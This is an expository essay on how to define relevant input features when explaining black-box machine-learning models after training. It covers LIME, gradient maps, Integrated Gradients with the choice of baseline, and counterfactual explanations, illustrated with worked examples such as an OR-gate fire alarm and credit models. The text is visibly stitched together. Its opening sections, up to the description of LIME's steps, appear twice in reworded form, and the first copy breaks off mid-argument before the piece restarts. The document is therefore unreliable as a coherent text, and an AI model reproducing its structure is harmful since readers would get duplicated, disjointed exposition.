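# Defining "relevant input features" mathematically: the problem of explaining black-box models after training

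## What is asked when a model's decision is explained by its inputs

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of values describing one case, called features, and returns an output. A credit model takes a person's income, debts and age and returns a probability of repayment, while an image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each kind of object. If the model is a sum of three weighted terms, anyone can read off what each feature does, but this is impossible for a neural network with many millions of parameters. People therefore often treat such a network as a black box, feeding it inputs and trying to work out from the outputs why it made a decision. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and leaves the model unchanged.

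Most such explanations name features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The usual answer is an attribution, a list with one number per feature. Kutyniok (2022), in the survey *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly described explainability as finding which input features are crucial to a trained network's decision, and called its mathematical foundations a wide open field. The field remains open largely because "mattered" (or "crucial", or "relevant") has several possible definitions that do not agree.

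The symbol f denotes the model, x = (x1, …, xd) an input with d features, and f(x) the output. The data distribution describes how often each combination of feature values occurs, and X is an input drawn at random from it. Y is the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. The prediction f(X) is a guess at Y, and a feature can be relevant to one but not the other.

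### Three things that "relevant" can describe

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in a standard collection of internet discussion posts. It got 94% of held-out messages right. One of the words that influenced its predictions was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

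The word "Posting" is relevant to the function, because the classifier responds to it, and relevant in the data, because it predicts the class very well in that collection. But it has nothing to do with religion. People's software adds the word, and removing it would not change their beliefs. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the same classifier on equal numbers of web pages about atheism and Christianity that they had gathered elsewhere, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance.

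Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these senses by stating for each what it would take for a feature to be *irrelevant*. Such a statement is a null condition. Three of theirs correspond to the function, the data and the world that produced the data:

- **The function.** Feature j is irrelevant to f if some function g of the other features alone gives the same output as f on every input. Changing xj never changes f(x). Neither the data distribution nor Y comes into it.
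- **The data.** Feature j is irrelevant to Y if the two are statistically independent, so that learning the value of Xj leaves the odds of every outcome where they were.
- **The world.** Feature j is causally irrelevant to Y if reaching in and setting Xj to one value or another leaves the distribution of Y the same.

A feature can pass any of these tests and fail another. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same number, and a model f uses only the first. The second column then predicts Y as well as the first, but f ignores it, so the claim that the second column is irrelevant is true of f but not of the data.

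Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model over all inputs. A bank's customer wants to know about one refusal, while the bank's auditor wants to know about the model. If a credit model counts income only up to 100,000, a somewhat higher or lower income changes nothing for an applicant earning 150,000. Income is locally irrelevant for that applicant but relevant to the model as a whole. Under the definitions of Raskutti and colleagues, a globally irrelevant feature is irrelevant around every input, but as the credit model shows, a feature that is irrelevant around one input can still be globally relevant. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that globally important features may not be important locally "and vice versa". The "vice versa" makes sense only if importance is a matter of degree, because a feature that changes the output near even one input is, strictly,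 globally relevant. Such a feature may matter a great deal to that one case and hardly at all on average.

Relevance, which is a yes or no, should be distinguished from importance, which is an amount. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) gives an early formal definition of relevance. It splits the components of an input into a relevant set and a non-relevant remainder, chosen so that fixing the relevant components determines the output for almost all values of the others. Attributions measure importance. One can always turn a non-negative amount into a yes or no by checking whether it is zero, which is how Raskutti and colleagues set up their null conditions, but one cannot recover the amount from the yes or no.

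Selecting relevant features without measuring how much each one matters can hide serious differences between models. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, describe two systems that rank job candidates. One uses the candidate's university to put grades from different institutions on a common scale. The other has learned to favour some universities and penalise others. A method that only selects the top features would probably pick the same two for both systems, the university and whether the candidate meets the job's requirements. To tell the systems apart, one needs to see that the biased one puts more weight on the university than on the requirements. But an amount of importance is harder to define, because a yes-or-no definition only needs a meaning for zero, whereas a definition of importance must also establish what 0.4 means and in what sense it is twice 0.2. Heuss and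 colleagues complain that authors have rarely gone further than the rule that the most important feature gets the highest number.

### LIME, and the question of what it should find

A good deal of the vagueness came in with the methods. The best-known case is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper and which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still describes as widely adopted. To explain what a classifier made of one text, LIME goes through these steps:

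1. Describe the text by a row of switches, one per word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. (For an image, the switches control patches of similar pixels, and "off" means greyed out.)
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random sets of words, and run each copy z through the model to get f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. Close copies count for more.
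4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by making the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, while allowing only a handful of words to have a weight in g other than zero.
5. Read off the weights of g as the contributions of the words.

In the paper's opening illustration, the model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

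Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, object that LIME has no independent definition of which features it *should* highlight. If the weights differ from what a doctor expected, there is no separate statement of the right answer to check them against. The algorithm itself defines importance, so that, in their words, "the method defines the problem it solves". They make the same criticism of other popular methods.

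I think the charge needs a qualification in LIME's case, though it survives it.

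## What is asked when a model's decision is explained by its inputs

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of values describing one case and returns an output. A credit model takes a person's income, debts and age and returns a probability of repayment; an image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each kind of object. The entries in the list are the model's features. If the model is a sum of three weighted terms, anyone can see what each feature does. Nobody can do this for a neural network with many millions of parameters, so people often treat it as a black box. They feed it inputs, observe the outputs, and try to work out why it decided as it did. The result is called a post-hoc explanation because it is produced after training, and it leaves the model unchanged.

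Most explanations based on a model's inputs name features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, gives the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The usual answer is an attribution, a list of numbers with one for each feature. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (Kutyniok, 2022), a survey based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, similarly describes explainability as finding out which input features are crucial for a trained network's decision. It calls explainability a wide open field in terms of mathematical foundations. Much of the difficulty is that "mattered" (or "crucial", or "relevant") has several possible definitions that do not agree.

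The model is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) with d features and returns an output f(x). The data distribution describes how often each combination of feature values occurs, and X is a random input drawn from it. Y is the outcome the model is supposed to predict, for instance whether the borrower repaid. Because f(X) is a guess at Y, a feature can be relevant to one without being relevant to the other.

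### Three things that "relevant" can describe

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using a standard collection from internet discussion groups. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Its predictions relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

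The word "Posting" is relevant to the function, because the classifier responds to it, and relevant in the data, because in that collection it is an excellent clue to the class. But it has no bearing on religion, and removing it from people's messages would not change their beliefs. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the same classifier on equal numbers of web pages about atheism and Christianity gathered elsewhere, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

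Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these senses by stating for each what it would take for a feature to be *irrelevant*. Such a statement is a null condition. Three of theirs correspond to the function, the data, and the world that produced the data:

- Feature j is irrelevant to the function f if some function g of the other features alone gives the same output as f on every input. Changing xj by itself never changes f(x). Neither the data distribution nor Y comes into it.
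- Feature j is irrelevant in the data if Xj and Y are statistically independent, so that learning the value of Xj leaves the odds of every outcome where they were.
- Feature j is irrelevant in the world if reaching in and setting Xj to one value or another leaves the distribution of Y the same.

A feature can also meet some of these conditions and fail others in a different way than "Posting" did. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same number, and a model reads only the first. The second column then predicts Y as well as the first, but f ignores it. Calling the second column irrelevant is therefore correct as a description of the function but, if the column predicts Y at all, wrong as a description of the data.

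An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model over all inputs. A bank's customer who has been refused credit wants a local explanation, while the bank's auditor wants a global one. If a credit model counts income only up to 100,000, a slightly higher or lower income changes nothing for an applicant earning 150,000, so income is locally irrelevant there but relevant to the model as a whole. Under the definitions of Raskutti and colleagues, the reverse cannot happen, because a globally irrelevant feature is irrelevant around every input. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that globally important features may not be important locally, "and vice versa". The "vice versa" makes sense only if importance is a matter of degree. A feature that changes the output near even one input is, strictly, relevant globally, but it may matter a great deal in that case and hardly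 at all on average.

Relevance is a yes or no, while importance is an amount. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) contains an early formal definition of relevance. It splits the components of an input into a relevant set and a non-relevant remainder, so that fixing the relevant ones already determines the output for almost all values of the others. Attributions are amounts. One can turn an amount into a yes or no by asking whether it is zero, which is how Raskutti and colleagues set up their null conditions, but one cannot recover the amount from that answer.

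Selecting the top features without measuring how much each one matters can hide serious differences between models. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) describes two systems that rank job candidates. One uses the candidate's university to put grades from different institutions on a common scale. The other has learned to favour one university and mark down another. A method that only selects the top features would probably pick the same two for both systems, the university and whether the candidate meets the job's requirements. To tell the systems apart, one needs to see that the biased one puts more weight on the university than on the requirements. But the amount of importance is harder to define than yes-or-no relevance, which only requires specifying what zero importance is. A numerical definition must specify what 0.4 means and in what sense it is twice 0.2. Heuss and colleagues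 complain that researchers have rarely required more than that the most important feature get the highest number.

### LIME, and the question of what it should find

A good deal of the vagueness came in with the methods. The best-known case is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper and which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still describes as widely adopted. To explain what a classifier made of one text, LIME goes through these steps:

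1. Describe the text by a row of switches, one per word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. (For an image, the switches control patches of similar pixels, and "off" means greyed out.)
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random sets of words, and run each copy z through the model to get f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. Close copies count for more.
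4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by making the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, while allowing only a handful of words to have a weight in g other than zero.
5. Read off the weights of g as the contributions of the words.

In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

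Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that this procedure doesn't specify which features LIME *ought* to highlight. If the weights differ from what a doctor expected, there is no independent definition of the right answer to check them against. The algorithm also serves as the definition of importance, so, in their words, "the method defines the problem it solves". They make the same objection to other popular methods.

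The charge needs a qualification for LIME, which does have a target, the best-fitting linear model near x. Ribeiro and colleagues stated an aim they called local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match how the model behaves near the input, and step 4 minimises an explicit error. But "near" has no fixed meaning, and the explanation can depend on how it is defined. Suppose a model has one feature, f(x) = x³ − x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. If we fit a straight line to f over the range from −a to a, with every point counting equally, the best line has slope 3a²/5 − 1. The slope is −0.4 when a = 1 and +1.4 when a = 2, so the first explanation is that the feature lowers the output and the second is that it raises it.

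LIME itself can behave like this. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), which analyses the version for tables, shows that a feature's weight can change sign as the width varies. It also shows that all the weights vanish when the width is very small, and that when it is very large, every sample counts equally, so the weighting has no effect. The paper recommends a large width, which avoids the erratic behaviour but makes the explanation much less local. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the sampling in step 2 is also a heuristic choice and typically ignores dependencies between features.

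*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that when f is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient of f, which is its slope in each feature, although a poor choice of settings can still make LIME miss features that matter. So LIME mostly gives the expected answer when f is a weighted sum, where hardly anyone disputes what each feature does. The missing definition starts to cause problems when f is nonlinear.

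Ribeiro and colleagues had an outside standard in one experiment. They trained decision trees and sparse regression models on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, took the words the model used as the "gold set", and found that LIME recovered over 90% of them. This in effect defines a relevant feature as one that f uses. But one can check this only on models simple enough to understand without LIME, and the meaning of "used" is less clear than it looks.

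This is not unique to LIME. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each. It classed 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as containing any formal definition of what an explanation is supposed to achieve. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers and judged 88% of them correct, but an error rate of that size would not close the gap between 77% and 11%. For explanations by features in particular, they find no agreed formal definition, and they note that no one has specified what aspect of an explanation LIME's neighbourhood setting is meant to control.

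Formal definitions of relevant input features exist, but most people who build or use explanation methods seem to do without them. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the usual practice as defining a method purely by its algorithm, based on informal intuitions that may be wrong. Some complaints in this literature go too far, such as the claim in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) that the field had lacked a formal problem definition "until now". That claim overlooks the rate-distortion definition of six years earlier, among others.

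Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison between explanation methods and deep learning, which did very well despite running far ahead of its theory. They argue that people who built networks without a theory could at least see their accuracy go up, whereas explanations have no comparable measure. This seems right, and it makes the missing definition a more serious problem here than it would be elsewhere in machine learning, because without one nobody can tell whether a new method is an improvement.

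### What people want explanations for

People want explanations for different reasons, which may make it harder to choose a definition. Haufe and colleagues list four purposes from the literature, and these purposes do not all concern the same object.

The first is checking a model. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis more if she learns that it was based on the patch of tissue she finds suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues tested something similar by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten trusted it at first, and three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. Here the question is about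 f, and users judge the answer against what they know about the world.

Explanations are also supposed to help people check data. Haufe and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used them to help track down a watermark that happened to go with one class of image. A model could do well in training by relying on the watermark, without learning anything about the objects, but that pattern may not hold in other data.

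Scientists who use a model to make discoveries want to learn about the world, not only about the model. If a model predicts a disease from thousands of genetic measurements, for example, a biologist hopes that the measurements an explanation highlights will point to an unknown mechanism.

The last purpose is finding out what to change, either in the model's output or in the world. A rejected borrower wants to know what would reverse the decision of the bank's model, perhaps a higher salary. A fact about f is enough to answer her, provided she can make the change. A doctor in intensive care who asks what would lower a patient's predicted risk of death wants the patient to live, so a treatment that lowered the prediction but left the patient as ill as before would be worthless. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and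 that the results support causal conclusions only under assumptions that papers seldom state.

Haufe and colleagues argue that popular methods cannot be relied on for any of the four, chiefly because they give weight to suppressors, features that carry no information about the outcome by themselves but help a model remove noise from another feature. Practitioners seem to view explanations more favorably. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about three quarters found explanations at least moderately helpful, though 44% also reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, and people who like explanations were probably more willing to answer. Respondents also had several aims, and a single score per feature is unlikely to serve all of them: 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% wanted to enhance trust, and 53% wanted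 to debug a model.

### A model with two features

Much of the disagreement over definitions shows up in a model small enough to write out in full. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let f(x1, x2) = x1 OR x2, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A fire alarm wired to a smoke detector and a heat detector works this way.

| x1 (smoke) | x2 (heat) | f(x1, x2) (alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
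| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, where both detectors have gone off and the alarm is ringing. Switching only x1 or only x2 to 0 leaves the alarm ringing, but switching both to 0 silences it. The two features together determine the output, since f has no other inputs.

The same thing happens in real models. In the product-review experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a simpler procedure that repeatedly removed the word whose removal weakened the prediction most. On decision trees, the simpler procedure recovered far fewer of the gold words than LIME did. They attributed this to the fact that changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction.

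The table gives the alarm's whole function, so more data or a closer look at the wiring would not help determine which feature is relevant at (1, 1). A sensible person might answer "neither", "both", or "either one, but you don't need the two", and choosing among these answers requires a definition. Some definitions also need a data distribution, that is, how often smoke and heat occur and whether they tend to occur together, which the table does not include.

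## Relevance as a change in the model's output

Under the simplest definition, a feature is relevant if changing it changes the output. To apply this definition to the fire alarm at (1, 1), we must also specify how much the feature changes and what values the other features take. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations result from different choices about these details.

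### The case for looking at the model alone

This definition is attractive because it depends only on f, so two people who disagree about who will apply for loans next year can still agree about which features the bank's model responds to. They can also test this by experiment, since anyone with access to the model can change an input and run it again. Nobody can rerun a patient's life to see whether she would have stayed healthy without smoking. For this reason, *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that the causes of a computer system's decision are easier to establish than causes in nature.

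A feature can also be relevant when the model is wrong about the world. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust because the trust would disappear without it, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. The word "Posting" explains the atheism classifier's predictions in the same way. Anyone looking for a model's faults needs a definition that counts such features as relevant.

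The definition depends on what f does with inputs that may never occur. Raskutti and colleagues consider a model that averages the two columns that always hold the same number, f = (x1 + x2)/2. This f depends on both columns, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1, but no real case has a 2 in one column and a 0 in the other. A model that returned x1 would give the same output on every real case without depending on x2, so the definition separates two models that no one could distinguish using ordinary data. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If the second column comes from a supplier who may one day send wrong values, the difference between the models matters a great deal.

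Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can meaningfully interpret a model's behaviour without knowing how the features in its training data relate to one another, because the same weights can serve different purposes in different data. They seem right that a weight's purpose depends on the data. But whether the output changes when an input changes is a narrower question, which one can answer without the data.

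### Irrelevant everywhere, nearby, or at a point

Raskutti and colleagues state the null condition for a function at three scales:

- Feature j is globally irrelevant if f never depends on it.
- It is locally irrelevant at x if f does not depend on it anywhere in some neighbourhood of x.
- It is pointwise irrelevant at x if the partial derivative ∂f/∂xj, the slope of f in that feature, is zero at x.

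Each condition implies the next, because a globally irrelevant feature has no effect in any neighbourhood, and a feature with no effect near x has a slope of zero at x. The reverse implications do not hold. The earlier credit model with its cap on income is an example where local irrelevance does not imply global irrelevance.

The alarm example shows that a feature can have zero slope at a point without being locally irrelevant there. Slopes require inputs that can take values between 0 and 1, so let f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2, where x1 is the smoke reading and x2 is the heat reading. This function matches the alarm's table when both inputs are 0 or 1. The slope in x1 is 1 − x2. At (1, 1), the slopes in x1 and x2 are both zero, so both features are pointwise irrelevant. But at (1, 0.99) the slope in x1 is 0.01, and there are points with nonzero slope arbitrarily close to (1, 1), so x1 is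 not locally irrelevant there.

The function min(1, x1 + x2) also fits the table. It equals 1 everywhere near (1, 1), so under this formula both features are locally irrelevant there. The alarm only ever receives zeros and ones, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one formula over the other. For yes-or-no columns, local and pointwise relevance can therefore depend on inputs that the model will never receive. An image classifier does accept in-between values, so its slopes describe how it responds to inputs it can receive.

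Global relevance avoids this problem but is usually too easy to satisfy. A trained network normally gives every pixel at least a little weight, so every pixel is relevant for some input. Global relevance is also hard to rule out. Two inputs that differ only in one feature and produce different outputs prove that the feature is relevant, but proving it irrelevant without looking inside the model would require testing every such pair. This is a good reason to ask instead how much a feature matters for a particular input.

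### Gradient maps

A gradient map (also called a saliency map) measures each feature's relevance by the size of the slope, |∂f/∂xj|, at the actual input. When the input is an image, the bright pixels in the map are those where a slight change would move the score most. The maps take little compute because one backward pass through a network gives all the slopes. For a weighted sum, the slopes are the weights, so the method looks like a natural extension of how people read linear models.

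A gradient map fails to measure relevance where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the map assigns the feature no relevance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

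The output of real networks flattens like this when their predictions are confident. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradient maps for ten images of a handwritten 0, the five that a network classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently. The maps for the confident five were nearly blank. Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value, a common variant, did not help, because a slope of zero stays zero. The problem is worse for decision trees. Their output is constant between thresholds, so a gradient map would show every feature as irrelevant almost everywhere.

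One can defend the blank map as a correct answer to the question of whether a slight change would matter. At (1, 1) the alarm's gradient map says "neither", and indeed a slight change in either reading alone does nothing. The trouble comes when people read the map as an account of what produced the score. (Some modified versions have a different problem, which tests have exposed: Sarpong and Commey cite one whose maps looked much the same after experimenters replaced the network's weights with random numbers.)

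### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that is meant to represent the absence of the features. It adds up the slopes of the model's output along a path from the baseline to the input. The method follows from a short calculation.

Move in a straight line from x′ to x. After a fraction α of the journey the input is x′ + α(x − x′), and we can write the output there as g(α). Each feature j changes at the constant rate xj − x′j, so by the chain rule

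g′(α) = Σj (xj − x′j) · ∂f/∂xj,

with the slopes taken at the point reached. Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The right side splits into one term for each feature, and that term is the feature's score:

IGj = (xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they advise checking that the scores add up to approximately f(x) − f(x′).

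For the alarm, let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input be (1, 1). At fraction α of the path between them, both readings equal α, so the slope in x1 is 1 − α, which integrates to 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The same calculation applies to x2, so Integrated Gradients gives each detector a score of 1/2, whereas the gradient gave each 0. In the flat one-feature example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

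Sundararajan and colleagues propose two sensitivity axioms. Sensitivity (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The gradient fails this in the flat example. Integrated Gradients passes because completeness assigns the whole difference in output to the only feature that changed. Sensitivity (b) requires a score of zero for any feature that f does not depend on. Integrated Gradients also gives identical scores to two networks that compute the same function, as a definition about f alone should. Its scores do not depend on units either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model built for Fahrenheit and then adjusted for Celsius. The scores for the same temperatures stay the same, whereas the raw slope would change by a factor of 1.8.

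Completeness gives the scores a meaning that LIME's weights lack. A score of 0.4 represents 0.4 units of the model's output, so if the model sets an insurance premium, the scores are amounts of money. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats this link to the output as what makes a score's size and sign meaningful.

But completeness fixes only the total of the scores. If we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by turning on smoke first and heat second, smoke gets 1 and heat gets 0. The opposite order reverses the scores, and both sets satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles in f and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. That is a decent reason to choose the straight line,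 but it doesn't rule out averaging over several paths. With f = min(x1, x2), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the entire change to x1 because x1 is smaller than x2 all along the straight line. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

Haufe and colleagues accept the sensitivity axioms as sanity checks but deny that they establish what a correct explanation is. The alarm bears them out, because the gradient's "neither" and the even split are both computed correctly from the same function. (There are also theorems that limit what complete methods can prove about a model.)

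### What a score of zero proves

Under Sensitivity (b), an irrelevant feature scores zero. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a relevant feature can also score zero, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel.

For f(x1, x2) = x1(2x2 − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns an attribution of 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. Along the straight path from baseline to input, the slope in x1 is 2x2 − 1, which rises evenly from −1 to +1 and so integrates to 0. The slope in x2 is 2x1, which integrates to 1. Yet if we reset x1 to 0 and leave x2 at 1, the output drops from 1 to 0. Sensitivity (a) does not rule this out, because it applies only when the input and the baseline differ in one feature, and here they differ in two.

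A feature can also score zero without any cancelling. In the example with min(x1, x2), x2 scores zero because it is never the smaller number along the path, yet resetting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

A score that is clearly not zero shows that f depends on the feature, because the slope must have been non-zero somewhere along the path. However, Integrated Gradients cannot show that a feature is irrelevant to the function.

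### Choosing the baseline

Two baselines can give opposite explanations of the same prediction, even when the model is a weighted sum. Suppose a credit score is 2 × income − 3 × debts, both in tens of thousands, and an applicant has an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero income and zero debts, the attributions are +6 for income and −3 for debts. With an average applicant as the baseline, who has an income of 40,000 and debts of 20,000, they are −2 for income and +3 for debts. Both explanations are correct, because the applicant's income raises the credit score compared with having no income but lowers it compared with having an average one.

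So the baseline is part of the question. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), one advantage of an explicit baseline is that it makes clear what question is being asked. This seems right, provided that readers of the explanation know what the baseline was.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that gives an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself, and that also contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope can be changed very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and an explanation using it as the baseline would reflect the oddities of that image. A black image meets both conditions, and they recommended it for object recognition. For text they used a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, arguing that training tends to push unimportant words towards zero.

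The argument against a black baseline comes from the factor (xj − x′j). Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, note that this factor is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to the black part of a killer whale. They also give a more worrying medical example. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be dying, and a model may have learned that low values are dangerous, but with an all-zero baseline, blood sugar scores zero for that patient.

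Sturmfels and colleagues consider several replacement baselines. One moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so no pixel is overlooked for matching the baseline, but the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the original and hardly represents absence. A blurred copy is closer to how people think of missing detail, though it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide them. Averaging over many baselines drawn from the data reduces these problems, and according to *FRInGe* (2026) it gives more stable scores in practice. But Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it only postpones the problem, since one must now choose a distribution.

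The average input also has a drawback, since it may represent a state that never occurs. For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) rejects the average because it is skewed towards the more common class, and takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. This baseline suits a pathologist who wants to know why the model found a tumour rather than none, but it would be much less suitable for comparing two kinds of tumour.

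Experiments confirm that the choice of baseline matters, but they do not identify a best one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports results for 500 ImageNet images on DiffID, a measure of explanation quality where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing the baseline nearly doubled its score. Of the two other methods compared, one did best with the average colour and the other with the all-zero image. Even if one baseline consistently scored best, we would still not know which comparison the user had in mind.

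### Counterfactual explanations

Another approach uses the model to find the reference point. A counterfactual explanation is based on the input z nearest to the actual input x that produces a different output (or a particular output the user wants). The relevant features are those in which z differs from x. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have received it if her income had been £45,000. Their definition requires all other variables to remain constant.

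For the alarm, (0, 0) is the only input whose output differs from that at (1, 1), so the counterfactual explanation includes both detectors together. The gradient identifies neither detector as relevant, while Integrated Gradients assigns half of the attribution to each.

Which change is "nearest" depends on how we measure distance, so the explanation depends on that choice, as it earlier depended on the baseline. Suppose a bank lends if income plus three times savings reaches £60,000, and the applicant has an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000. She is £15,000 short. If we measure distance in pounds, the nearest change is £5,000 more in savings. If we measure it in percentages, the nearest change is a 50% rise in income, because she would have to double her savings. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on one distance for all cases, and suggest that several different counterfactuals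 will often be more informative than the single closest one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an applicant needs the change that is easiest for her, since one person can save more easily and another can more easily find a job. A bank will seldom know which change is easiest for a given applicant.

A change to an image can be too small to notice and still alter a network's score for a label such as "microscope". A user may therefore learn nothing about the objects in an image from the nearest image with a different label.

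### Changing an entry and changing an applicant

A sentence such as "if your income had been £45,000" can mean that only the number in the bank's computer is different or that the person actually earns a different amount, and these changes need not have the same effect. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who is refused a mortgage by a bank based on her income, credit score, education and age. The explanation might include advice to earn $10,000 more or to get a master's degree.

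Suppose the model gives one point per thousand dollars of income, one per ten points of credit score and twelve for a master's degree, ignores age, and approves anyone with at least 100 points. Alice earns $30,000 and has a credit score of 600, for a total of 90 points. Changing only the education entry brings her to 102, so the model would approve her. But Alice would have to earn the degree, which could change her other inputs too. If she borrows to pay the fees and her credit score drops by 50, she has 97 points and the model refuses her again. If the degree also gets her a job that pays $10,000 more, she has 107 and is approved. The function f is the same in each case, and it does not determine how earning the degree would affect her credit score or income.

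Wachter and colleagues say that their method does not rely on knowing the causal structure of the world. They also suggest calculating changes in income and career together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possibility, but doing this well requires some of the causal knowledge the method was meant to avoid needing.

In an extreme case, changing a feature in the model's input changes the output, but changing it in the real world does not. Haufe and colleagues consider data in which x1 = y − x2 and a model that computes x1 + x2. For example, y could be a person's total savings, x2 the amount in a second account and x1 the amount left in the first. The model's slope in x2 is 1 everywhere, so both a gradient map and a counterfactual explanation can make adding money to the second account look like a way to raise the output. But any money she moves into it comes out of the first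 account, so the output doesn't change. Haufe and colleagues also cite formal work showing that counterfactual explanations are not enough to tell people how to reverse a decision, although correct advice is possible when the features are independent.

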